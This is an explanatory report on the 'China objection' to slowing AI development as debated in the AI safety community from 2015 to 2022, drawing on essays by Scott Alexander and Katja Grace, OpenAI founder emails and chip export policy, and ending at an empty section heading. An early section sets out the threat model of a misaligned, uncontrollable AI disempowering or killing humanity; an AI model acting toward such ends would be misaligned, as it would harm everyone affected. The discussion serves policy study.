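# The China objection to slowing AI in safety community debates, 2015–2022

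## The people, the dates and the idea of slowing AI

The China objection is the argument that slowing AI development in the West would pass the lead to China and leave the world no safer, or less safe. Politicians and companies have used versions of it against many kinds of regulation. This report covers its use by a smaller group, people who thought advanced AI might kill everyone but who seldom campaigned to slow its development between 2015 and 2022. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, reported in August 2022 that readers of his posts on AI safety asked him about this lack of campaigning more than about anything else.

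### The AI safety community

"AI safety community" here means the researchers, funders, forum writers and policy staff of those years whose main concern was catastrophe from advanced AI. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on their careers, estimated that around 300 people worldwide were working directly on the problem. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* raised the figure to about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy.

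Much of their arguing took place on two web forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, started LessWrong in 2009, and it grew around his essays on reasoning and the dangers of AI. The Effective Altruism Forum served a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many had concluded that the answer was to prevent human extinction.

The academic centre was Oxford, where Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) was the best-known statement of the worry. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside the institute and became independent in 2021. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In Berkeley, California, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on the mathematics of safe AI, and Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a small project on what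 to expect from AI.

Most of the money came from effective altruists, who spent it on research and advice to governments rather than on protest. The largest source was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It treated technical work on AI and "AI governance", by which it meant local and global norms, policies, laws and institutions, as separate areas for grants. By March 2019, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, the foundation had given over $110 million to the subject. Half of that was a $55 million grant to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington, which advises policymakers on AI and does much of its work on China. Open Philanthropy later gave GovAI $2,537,600 over two years.

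The community also had members inside the companies it worried about. Alexander counted the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI among the largest anywhere, and he compared this to a world in which oil executives and climate campaigners belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. A slowdown would have stopped the work of safety researchers' friends, former colleagues and sometimes employers.

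### What they feared

They feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most intellectual work, and most of them expected still more capable systems to follow soon after. Alignment is the problem of making such a system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They start with a very large network of random numerical connections and repeatedly adjust them in whatever direction improves the output. The finished system works, but they cannot tell by inspecting it what it is aiming at. If a system like that became much more capable than people while aiming at the wrong thing, people might be unable to correct it. 80,000 Hours described the worst outcomes as human extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity.

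Estimates of the risk varied widely. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the risk of extinction from AI at about 10% over a century. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance at 5–10%, and added that about half of those surveyed were more pessimistic than she was. Yudkowsky was near the high end. In the comments on lc (2022), *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous author, one reader put Yudkowsky's estimate above 99% for any AGI built at that time. Another reader flatly denied lc's claim in the same thread that alignment researchers agreed AGI built then would almost certainly turn out badly.

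### Slowing AI, and why time mattered

In this report, a slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, from voluntary restraint to regulation or a halt. Grace used the term for a general fall in the speed of progress (if funding dried up, for example), a shift of people and money from riskier projects to safer ones, and a stop to some category of work until researchers could show that it was safe. Most of her examples of how to bring these about were mundane, such as talking researchers out of certain projects, agreeing on precautions in advance, publishing less, and making computing power scarcer. She thought many of her colleagues heard "slow down AI" and pictured sabotage or an implausible world treaty.

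Grace found plenty of support for not actively speeding AI up, for favouring safer lines of research over more dangerous ones, and for some future agreement when companies came to release very powerful systems. She found no one proposing to slow AI now, under that name.

Supporters of delay argued that it would give researchers more time to solve alignment before AGI arrived. If 400 people were working on the problem, a one-year delay would add 400 person-years of work, and more if the field kept growing. Grace listed other things a year might bring, such as changes in relations between governments or in public opinion, which she noted had moved very fast in February 2020 as Covid spread. For lc, delay was valuable even if nobody ever solved alignment, because every hour without a catastrophe was an hour in which billions of people went on living.

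Shorter AGI forecasts made the question of slowing AI more pressing. One commenter on lc's post, who had argued for years against calling for bans, gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that his median date for AGI had moved from around 2040 to around 2030.

Not everyone who worried about AI thought it would be better for it to arrive later. Grace quoted a 2015 argument by Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants, that faster progress could well reduce humanity's total exposure to extreme risks, because a safe advanced AI would arrive sooner and help against the other dangers. She had not heard this argument recently. Yudkowsky wanted more time but doubted that anyone could gain much. He wrote in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Other people thought alignment research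 would go best shortly before AGI, when researchers would have nearly dangerous systems to experiment on, and that developers should save whatever slowing they could manage until then.

That last view depends on having a lead, meaning the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. A company two years ahead of its nearest rival can stop for a year to test its system and still finish first, but a company one month ahead cannot. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had talked of pausing in a similar way as superintelligence came near, so that the best mathematicians could study the system in detail.

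Those on the other side feared a race dynamic, in which each developer cuts safety work because it expects someone else to finish first. Alexander explained that competing companies or governments would still do the basic safety work needed to make their products function, but would have little time for dangers that looked distant or theoretical. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described the resulting dilemma, in which pushing AI too fast could bring catastrophe, but with too slow a pace "someone else less cautious could do it". The China objection is the same argument with China as the "someone else".

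### The developers

Three Western companies come up constantly in the debates, and people worried about AI safety had a hand in starting all of them:

- DeepMind, in London, belonged to Google from 2014; its co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis of 2007 on superintelligence.
- OpenAI, in San Francisco, began as a non-profit in December 2015 with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders, and later made the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E.
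- Anthropic, also in San Francisco, dates from 2021, when a group of safety researchers left OpenAI to set up what they presented as a more careful company.

Alexander wrote that most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in 2022 came from effective altruists and "rationalists", the community around LessWrong. The usual Western example of a less careful rival was Facebook (Meta from 2021), whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about extinction irresponsible.

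On the Chinese side four names matter most:

- Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, opened a deep learning institute in 2013.
- Huawei, a maker of telephones and telecoms equipment, also designed its own AI chips.
- Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, had run an AI laboratory since 2016.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute, opened in 2018 with backing from the science ministry and the city government.

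### The years 2015 to 2022

- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, gathers AI researchers and safety advocates in Puerto Rico and publishes an open letter asking for research on making AI robust and beneficial.
- December 2015: OpenAI announces itself.
- March 2016: DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, in Seoul.
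- January 2017: a conference at Asilomar in California agrees on a set of AI principles, one of which asks developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.
- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030.
- Early 2019: the Georgetown centre opens.
- Mid-2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3, which writes fluent prose on request.
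- 2021: Anthropic starts work.
- April 2022: lc's post appears on LessWrong.
- August 2022: Alexander publishes his essay on why the community did not try to slow AI, with China as the largest obstacle.
- October 2022: the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone can use free of charge.

The period ends with the release of ChatGPT because it brought many new people into the argument, with new motives. Grace's essay came out three weeks later, on 22 December 2022, but it belongs with the earlier material because it reports what people had been telling her "over the past many months" and answers them, partly with simple game models. AI Impacts (2022) advertised the essay as dealing with "18 or so reasons" for dismissing a slowdown, and no one else made as full a collection at the time. Grace collected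 the arguments in order to rebut them, and she warned that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community and that people in Washington, or in other conversations in Berkeley, might have been talking quite differently.

### What the written sources can show

That warning applies to nearly everything on the subject, because so much of the debate was spoken. lc had learned "informally" that the idea of persuading AGI researchers to stop was "quasi-taboo", and believed that no one had yet written a LessWrong post devoted to it. In *Slowing down AI progress?*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked what the movement thought about buying time for alignment researchers, and had found one recent blog post on the topic. Alexander asked people in AI policy what their plan was and got answers such as "Maybe the plan is a secret."

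People in the community at the time disagreed about how far the subject of slowing AI had been avoided. One commenter told lc that it was not taboo, since he had been discussing it with various people on and off for five years. Another felt inhibited in a way that was hard to put into words. A third felt no inhibition and was surprised that there had been so little discussion. lc withdrew the word "taboo" but still complained of getting "a lot of weird resistance". A year after another 2022 post, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, its author recalled that most people had thought a slowdown either impossible or undesirable, for some good reasons and many that now looked "pretty dumb". These are the impressions of individuals who moved in different circles.

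The existing posts are also a skewed sample. People who thought the community was wrong to ignore a slowdown had a reason to write essays about it, while people who found the China objection obvious could simply mention it in conversation. As a result, the written record of the objection often comes from people who were arguing against it.

Silence about slowing AI is also not evidence that people were thinking of China, because they had other reasons to keep quiet that did not involve it. The commenter who had spent years opposing calls for bans wanted the industry on his side. He reasoned that governments had barely limited fossil fuels even with the support of nearly all climate scientists, and that the only acknowledged experts in AI worked for the industry. Another commenter feared that if the DeepMind researchers who took alignment seriously gave up their work, Meta's researchers would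 develop the technology instead.

Forum threads also need careful dating because they stay open for years. At least one comment under lc's post of April 2022 mentions an article Yudkowsky published in *Time* in 2023. On LessWrong's index page *Slowing Down AI*, lc's post has 679 points and Grace's has 551, but those totals include votes cast after ChatGPT's release. Readers may also have voted for either post only because they thought somebody should be discussing the subject.

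## The argument and its premises

Alexander's August 2022 essay in Astral Codex Ten, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, is the fullest written statement of the China objection from these years. He did not present its reasons as his own settled view, and in September 2022 he called it "an overview of different opinions". By March 2023 people were citing him as an authority against slowing AI, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* he asked them to stop. "I'm not against it," he wrote. He explained that every few weeks someone had published a call to slow AI with no specifics, everyone had agreed, and nothing had happened, and he had wanted to get the discussion past that stage.

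The essay is therefore good evidence of what people around Alexander were saying in 2022, but weaker evidence that any particular person believed every step of the argument.

### From shaming companies to China

Alexander's comparison with environmental campaigners suggested that people who feared AI could shame the companies building it or press for regulation. He accepted that regulation can stop an industry, citing the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power.

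His first worry was that a campaign of shame would do most harm to the companies most capable of feeling it, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders agreed to slow down, or their employees grumbled and quit, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and the software company Salesforce. People in AI policy hoped that a single careful team would gain a clear lead. Alexander guessed that DeepMind's founders had once hoped to be that team, with all the talent in one place, and he thought OpenAI had probably started a race by setting up as a competitor.

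He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever "half-baked alignment measures" researchers had worked out by 2040, even if they took time and money. He added that he had made up both dates. The real ones might be 2030 and 2060, he wrote, and thirty more years would transform alignment research so thoroughly that even sceptics would pay attention.

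A law would avoid the problem with shame because it would bind Facebook as tightly as OpenAI. Alexander took this option seriously and imagined a coalition of people worried about biased algorithms, conservatives hostile to technology companies, trade unions and opponents of surveillance. He thought the companies might support regulation too, as large drug companies put up with the FDA partly because its rules crush smaller competitors. A rule that let only three big companies research AGI, and made them do it slowly, might please both those companies and the people who feared AI. Other possibilities were limits on the use of people's writing as training data, and technical safety standards.

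He then turned to China, which he called the biggest problem. American regulations do not apply there. He wrote that China treated leadership in AI as a cornerstone of its national security, because AI would strengthen the surveillance state and beating America at something so advanced would be a source of national pride. So he added a third option, in which China reached superintelligence in 2048, but gave no forecast to support that date. He did not repeat the remark about made-up numbers, but the date continues the same series and deserves no more weight than the other two. He thought an agreement with China sounded "really hard" but conceded that it might be no harder than alignment.

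Some of Alexander's reasons for opposing a campaign against the AI companies would hold even if China had no AI industry. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and they might withdraw both from people who campaigned against them. One team was trying to get the companies to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Most AI researchers were neutral or mildly favourable towards safety work, and Alexander feared that a campaign would make them see its supporters as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

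### Five premises and a missing one

Alexander did not number his steps. Put in order, the part of his argument that concerns China runs as follows:

1. A slowdown would bind developers in the West and nobody else.
2. China is close enough behind to take the lead while the West holds back.
3. China would keep going if the West slowed.
4. A Chinese developer would take less care over safety than a Western one, or would use a very powerful AI for worse ends.
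5. No agreement under which both sides slow down is feasible.

Therefore the West should not slow down.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on the kind of slowdown. Promises by American companies and laws passed by Congress bind only Americans. But some of the measures on Grace's list, such as Western laboratories publishing less or governments restricting the supply of computing power, would also slow progress in China, because Chinese researchers read Western papers and Chinese companies buy chips designed in the West. Alexander himself mentioned that standards set by one government have sometimes become international defaults.

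In premise 2, "close enough" depends on how long the slowdown lasts. On Alexander's made-up dates, OpenAI is eight years ahead of China. A law that held up every American company for seven years would still leave OpenAI first, in 2047, so those dates support an objection only to delays of eight years or more. But OpenAI would have only one year of its lead left for careful testing. Someone who thinks the true lead is a few months will object to almost any slowdown on the same grounds. Alexander later discussed rules too mild to use up a lead in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He thought their effect on the race was too small to matter.

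For premise 3 he offered reasons why China would want to lead in AI. Those reasons are some evidence that China would carry on alone, but a government may want to lead mainly because its rival is trying to, and it might then slow down if the rival did. China might also come to believe that an uncontrollable AI would kill everyone, including its own citizens, which would give it the same reason to stop as any other country.

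Alexander gave almost no argument for premise 4. He preferred OpenAI to Facebook because OpenAI would at least try the available safety measures, but he gave no corresponding reason for preferring Facebook to China. Grace described conversations in which her friends did give reasons. She had suggested to them that any humans who solved alignment, with vast intelligence to help them, would have a similar chance of creating a good future. Her friends answered that the other side might be more foolish, and might lock in some badly thought-out version of the values it held at the time. (Lock-in is when one group's values become permanent because it controls very powerful AI.) They also thought their own side was more likely to use safety ideas at all. They said that even if racing would very probably end in death, so much was at stake in the few futures that went well that it mattered who was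 in charge of them.

Her friends were making two separate claims, one about carelessness and one about bad values, and either would be enough for premise 4. Carelessness raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody, including Chinese developers. Bad values matter only if the developer succeeds in controlling the AI. We can learn little about one from evidence about the other, since a very cautious laboratory could still work for a government that nobody else would want to run the world.

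The conclusion depends on each of the first four premises. If a slowdown bound Chinese developers too, or if China were too far behind, or if China stopped when the West stopped, then China would not take the lead. If China did take the lead but its developer was just as careful and had values that were no worse, then the world would get AGI later, with more alignment research done, which is what supporters of a slowdown want. Premise 5 has a different role, because someone who accepts the first four and rejects the fifth should conclude that the West ought not to slow down *alone* and should start negotiating.

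The five premises together do not prove the conclusion, because they leave out the value of the extra time. A worse developer in 2048 might be safer than a better one in 2040 if researchers learned enough in between. So the argument needs a sixth premise, that the harm from handing over the lead is greater than the benefit of the delay. Alexander asked which outcome people would prefer, and his remark about 2030 and 2060 shows that he thought the answer could depend on the length of the gap. He did not try to work out how long a gap would be enough.

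### A break-even example

The following sum is this report's own. Its numbers are illustrations and come from no forecast.

Suppose a Western company would build AGI in 2040 with a 10% chance of catastrophe. A Chinese developer with access to the same alignment research would double that risk to 20%, but would not finish until 2048. Suppose also that each extra year of research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk.

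If research removes about 8.3% of the remaining risk each year, eight years of research cut the Chinese developer's risk from 20% to 10% (0.917^8 ≈ 0.5). The Western company started at 10%, so the slowdown has made no difference. If research removes only 5% a year, the Chinese developer's risk in 2048 is about 13.3%, and the slowdown has made things worse. At 10% a year, it is about 8.6%, and the slowdown has helped.

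The starting figure of 10% cancels out. If the second developer multiplies the risk by *m* and arrives *n* years later, the yearly reduction needed to break even is 1 − *m*^(−1/*n*). The table lists this reduction for several cases.

| Delay | Risk 1.5 times as high | Risk doubled | Risk tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 years | 9.6% | 15.9% | 24.0% |
| 8 years | 4.9% | 8.3% | 12.8% |
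| 30 years | 1.3% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

The bottom row uses the thirty-year gap that Alexander mentioned when he compared OpenAI with Facebook. Over thirty years, research that removed 2.3% of the remaining risk each year would make up for a developer twice as dangerous. With a delay of one year, research would have to halve the risk in that year. Two people who agree about how careless a Chinese developer would be can therefore disagree about the China objection because one imagines a delay of a year and the other a delay of decades.

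Nobody had a reliable figure for the yearly reduction in risk, and people who expected alignment research to go best shortly before AGI would expect larger reductions in the final years. The calculation can allow for this, because the timing does not matter as long as the risk has halved by 2048. But if the nearly dangerous systems of 2046 were all in China, Western safety researchers might have no chance to study them.

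The doubling also stops making sense at high levels of risk. Someone who thinks a Western AGI would be 99% likely to kill everyone cannot think a Chinese one would be twice as likely to do so, because the probability cannot exceed 100%. Even at 100%, research that removed a little under 0.13% of the risk each year would justify an eight-year delay. A very pessimistic person therefore has hardly any reason to care which developer is more careful.

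The sum leaves out several other things:

- **The values of the winner.** Suppose that a future in which a Western developer controls a safe AI is worth 100, and one in which a Chinese developer does is worth 90. With a 10% risk, building in the West in 2040 is worth 90 on average. Waiting for China could match that only if the extra research removed the risk completely. With a starting risk of 50%, however, the same difference in values raises the break-even rate only from 8.3% to about 9.6% a year. The less likely people think a catastrophe is, the more their version of the China objection has to rest on values.
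- **The chance that the West would still finish first.** The sum assumes that a slowdown certainly hands over the lead. If the chance were one half, and AGI arrived in 2048 either way, the average risk would be 1.5 times as high at a given level of research, and the break-even rate would fall to 4.9%.
- **Whether Chinese developers would use the research.** If they took up only half of each year's gains, researchers would have to reduce the risk by about 16.6% a year to achieve the same effect.
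- **Everything else that happens in eight years.** People would die whom an aligned AI might have saved, and a pandemic or nuclear war might come first. On the other side, Grace pointed out that delaying by one year gives the world eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny part has to go on something useful.

### Three other objections

People often raised the China objection together with other arguments against a slowdown, and evidence about China bears on those arguments quite differently.

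A similar argument was that a less careful American company would win if the more careful ones slowed down. Alexander used it as the first half of his own case, with OpenAI as the more careful company and Facebook as the less careful one. It differs from the China objection because one government has authority over both companies. If Congress required every American laboratory to slow down, Facebook could not overtake OpenAI by refusing to. That law would not bind Chinese laboratories, so proposing it answers the fear about Facebook but not the China objection.

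Another objection was that delay is futile. Grace summarised this as the belief that "you'll probably just die a few years later" whatever you do. She quoted Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), where he wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He argued that because graphics chips were everywhere and knowledge of algorithms kept improving, restraint by the most powerful developers would only put off the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. China could be one of the five, but the argument does not depend on that. It is also in tension with the China objection, which assumes that it matters a good deal who builds AGI first. On the futility view it hardly matters, because whoever builds it will fail to control it.

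Grace doubted that a delay would be so short. In her experience, when regulation or public distaste slowed something down, the delay was often much longer than a year or two. She also suspected that people dismissed as worthless any measure that would not stop every dangerous project. Her reply is also relevant to the China objection, since the table shows how much depends on the number of years.

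The objection from military advantage is older than the essay and does not depend on the idea that uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to classify images in footage. Three weeks later the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), which began from the point that revolutionary technologies can also revolutionise military power. Someone can believe this and still think AI is perfectly safe. Proof that Chinese engineers were careful and competent would alarm that person, because careful engineers make weapons that work, but it would relieve someone in the AI safety community who worried about Chinese carelessness.

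Alexander mentioned national security only as one of China's motives and did not argue that a slowdown would cause America to lose a war. After ChatGPT, some writers did make the military point central. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that a country with superintelligence would hopelessly outclass armed forces built before it within years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that governments have since taken up a broader version of the argument, with policymakers removing many kinds of safeguards for fear that another country will dominate AI.

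### Is a slowdown like unilateral disarmament?

Unilateral disarmament means giving up a weapon while a rival keeps its own. This report uses the phrase to describe the form of the China objection, and is not quoting Alexander or anyone else of the period. The phrase fits well in one respect, since people who raise the objection, like opponents of unilateral disarmament, warn that one side's restraint rewards a rival that shows none.

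A country that scraps its nuclear weapons loses protection it already had, from weapons that worked as intended and that rivals had to take into account. A country that declines to build AGI gives up only a chance that the machine will work as intended and bring wealth, security and influence over the future. It also avoids the chance that the machine will destroy its owner, which may be large if alignment is unsolved. The country would keep its missiles, its army and its existing military AI, because a halt to AGI research does not require it to switch off systems such as image-sorting software.

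If one of two AI powers stops, the other may still build a machine that kills its own people as well as its enemies, whereas a nuclear power whose rival disarms holds a weapon that threatens only its enemies. Grace described the two situations as different games. In an arms race, the side with more weapons takes everything from the other, so each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. In what she called a suicide race, everyone loses everything if anyone builds, so a player who expects the opponent to build gains nothing by building too.

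Few people were certain enough of doom to think they were in a pure suicide race, as Grace acknowledged. If the Chinese developer had a good chance of controlling its AI, a West without one could be at the mercy of a government with a decisive military and economic advantage, and the West's old weapons might not deter anyone. In that case the comparison with disarmament is fair. It is least apt for people who think that neither side would be able to control what it built. In 2022 the AI safety community included many people who held each of these views about control, and a great many in between.

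## Who used the argument, and for what, 2015–2022

People who worried about China and AI drew several practical conclusions. Some declined to campaign for a slowdown, which is the China objection itself. Some set out to build AGI before a worse developer could. Others concluded that the West needed more people who could read Chinese and follow Chinese research, or that governments should block sales of advanced chips to China. A person could accept some of these conclusions and not others. Someone who wanted to withhold chips from China, for example, might also want American companies to slow down, because slowing is less risky when a rival is short of chips.

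### Google as the feared rival, 2015–2016

The private emails of OpenAI's founders are the best early record of people deciding to build AGI because someone worse might build it. Some became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman, and OpenAI published more in its defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, includes both sets.

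On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, and thought it could recruit many of the roughly fifty best people in the field.

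Altman's argument resembles the China objection with Google in China's place, but he thought nobody could stop AI at all, so he never had to ask who would gain if one side held back. Alexander later argued that a slowdown was possible but would help the wrong people.

In the same email, Altman promised that the project would "aggressively support" regulation, and a month later he and Musk were preparing a public letter on the subject. Altman proposed waiting until the laboratory was under way and then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all." At that point they meant to build the laboratory first and ask for limits on AI afterwards.

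Over the next year the founders' fears centred on Google's DeepMind. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In a February 2016 email approving higher pay for recruits, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them.

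OpenAI's founders also worried about bad actors in general. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, partly agreed. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, openness could help "someone unscrupulous" with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe system. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to AGI. By then the founders had used the fear of a worse developer to justify starting the laboratory, paying its staff more and planning for secrecy.

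Nobody mentioned China in the published OpenAI emails written from May 2015 to September 2016. The parties to a lawsuit chose which emails to release, and some passages are blacked out, so the founders may have discussed China elsewhere. But they wrote at length about their rivals, and the rivals they named were Google, DeepMind and Facebook.

### Asilomar, and China's first appearance, 2017

In January 2017, researchers meeting at Asilomar adopted a "race avoidance" principle, under which teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". They saw the danger in competition itself, whoever was competing. The principle did not mention countries and was not binding. A signatory who feared a careless Chinese laboratory could agree with it and still wonder what to do if that laboratory declined to cooperate.

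Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders were learning how much computing power they would need. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk an estimate of their competitors' computing power, which included no Chinese company. He put Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, at about 100,000 graphics chips (the processors on which researchers train neural networks) and Facebook's laboratory at 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. He hoped a specially designed chip would put OpenAI on an almost equal footing with Google.

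Nine days later Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about the Chinese State Council's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed completely. He sketched a path in which OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and become a "government project" at some unknown date.

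OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had favoured a profit-making company. It was defending itself in court and wrote in the same post that America had to remain the global leader in AI, so it had reasons to give the emails prominence. Even so, the words "another reason" matter because the China argument strengthened a case that the founders had already made on other grounds. Musk and Brockman had discussed abandoning the non-profit structure on 13 July, before the article appeared, and OpenAI says it needed billions of dollars for computing.

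Musk also worried about theft. That worry supports locks, background checks and perhaps government protection, but it gives little support to the claim that China would overtake the West if the West slowed down. If China's progress depended on obtaining what OpenAI developed, a slower OpenAI would leave China with less to obtain.

By September the question of who should control AGI had become a dispute among four of OpenAI's founders. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* records that Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on 20 September with concerns that he and Brockman had not raised before. They objected that the proposed company could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", a line quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

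### What Altman reportedly told American officials

A more serious claim about 2017 appeared only in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, the magazine reported that Altman had met American intelligence officials and told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, which draws on the same investigation, adds that he made the claim repeatedly and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he reportedly answered, "I've heard things."

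According to this account, intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official who looked into it concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Both articles repeat a single magazine's reporting, almost nine years after the events, and neither names the official, so the story remains an allegation. Failure to find a secret project does not prove that there was none, and the official was giving an opinion about Altman's motives. China did have a public AI plan in 2017, but according to OpenAI's later summary of the article that Musk forwarded, the plan was for AI to support farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance, which is very different from a crash programme to build AGI.

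*The New Yorker* also described a "countries plan" of the same year, in which Brockman considered playing governments, including those of China and Russia, against each other in a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund the company because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI disputed this account and, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, said the talks were about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. *The New Yorker* replied that it had reviewed documents from the time, and that executives dropped the idea after employees talked of resigning. OpenAI's denial did not address what Altman allegedly told officials about China.

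If the magazine is right about both episodes, OpenAI's leaders described China to one audience as a threat while considering it as a customer. That would be hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that Chinese control of AGI would be a disaster, although people in a young company often propose ideas that contradict each other.

### OpenAI's Charter, 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which set out its principles for pursuing AGI. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

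This was an unusual promise for a company to make, and it followed the reasoning of the Asilomar principle. It also left OpenAI to judge who was value-aligned. The wording doesn't exclude a Chinese project, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to help one or to stop racing against it. Anyone who believed that a Chinese laboratory would be careless or serve bad ends could keep the promise and still compete with China as hard as before.

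Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI said it built AI because it had to be at the "cutting edge" of capabilities to influence how AGI affected society. Policy and safety advocacy alone, it said, would not be enough. OpenAI named no rival, and its reasoning supports having a lead whether the rival is Google, Baidu or nobody in particular.

### Learning about China

The community's career advisers drew the milder conclusion that more people should study the subject. In February 2020, 80,000 Hours released *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview with GovAI's lead China researcher that included suggestions for listeners who wanted to become China specialists. Robert Wiblin introduced it by saying that anyone who thought both AI and China were important should find their intersection important too.

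Ding gave two reasons for people to specialize in Chinese AI. AI was central to economic development and military competition, so people needed to know how a rising power was approaching it. Westerners also projected their own ideas onto China's AI, and he thought a researcher could do a lot of good where misperceptions were common.

Ding recommended learning Mandarin to people who already knew some or who loved learning languages. About 60% of what he read on Chinese AI was in Mandarin, and he compared relying on Western correspondents to following Silicon Valley only through *Der Spiegel*. But machine translation was improving fast, and the Georgetown centre was trying to build a system for translating Chinese documents in bulk. Someone with no Mandarin could read the best English work, choose the documents that mattered and have them translated. Ding did not say whether this was better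 than learning the language.

People could support training specialists whatever they thought of the China objection. Those who believed it would want specialists to watch a competitor, and sceptics would want them to check whether the competitor was racing or cared about safety. Ding spent much of the interview arguing against exaggerated fears.

He also said that such fears are partly driven by interest groups, which gain by telling governments "We are falling behind in this space, give us more funding". He was speaking about technology policy in general, not OpenAI, and he thought a deeper anxiety about new technology was also at work. His remark is still a reason to be cautious when someone asking for money claims that China is ahead.

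### Keeping chips from China

The fourth use of the argument came mostly from people in Washington. In 2020 two researchers at the Georgetown centre, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on them for advanced chips, partly by controlling the sale of the machines that make them. Open Philanthropy's grant to the centre links the proposal to the AI safety community, but Khan and Flynn's reasons concerned weapons and human rights. The American government gave similar reasons when it restricted chip sales in October 2022.

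Chip controls are meant to lengthen America's lead over China. Someone who supports a slowdown can welcome that, and so can someone who wants America to go as fast as possible and China as slowly as possible. Support for the controls is therefore almost no evidence of what a person thought about slowing AI at home.

### Karnofsky's two frames, 2021

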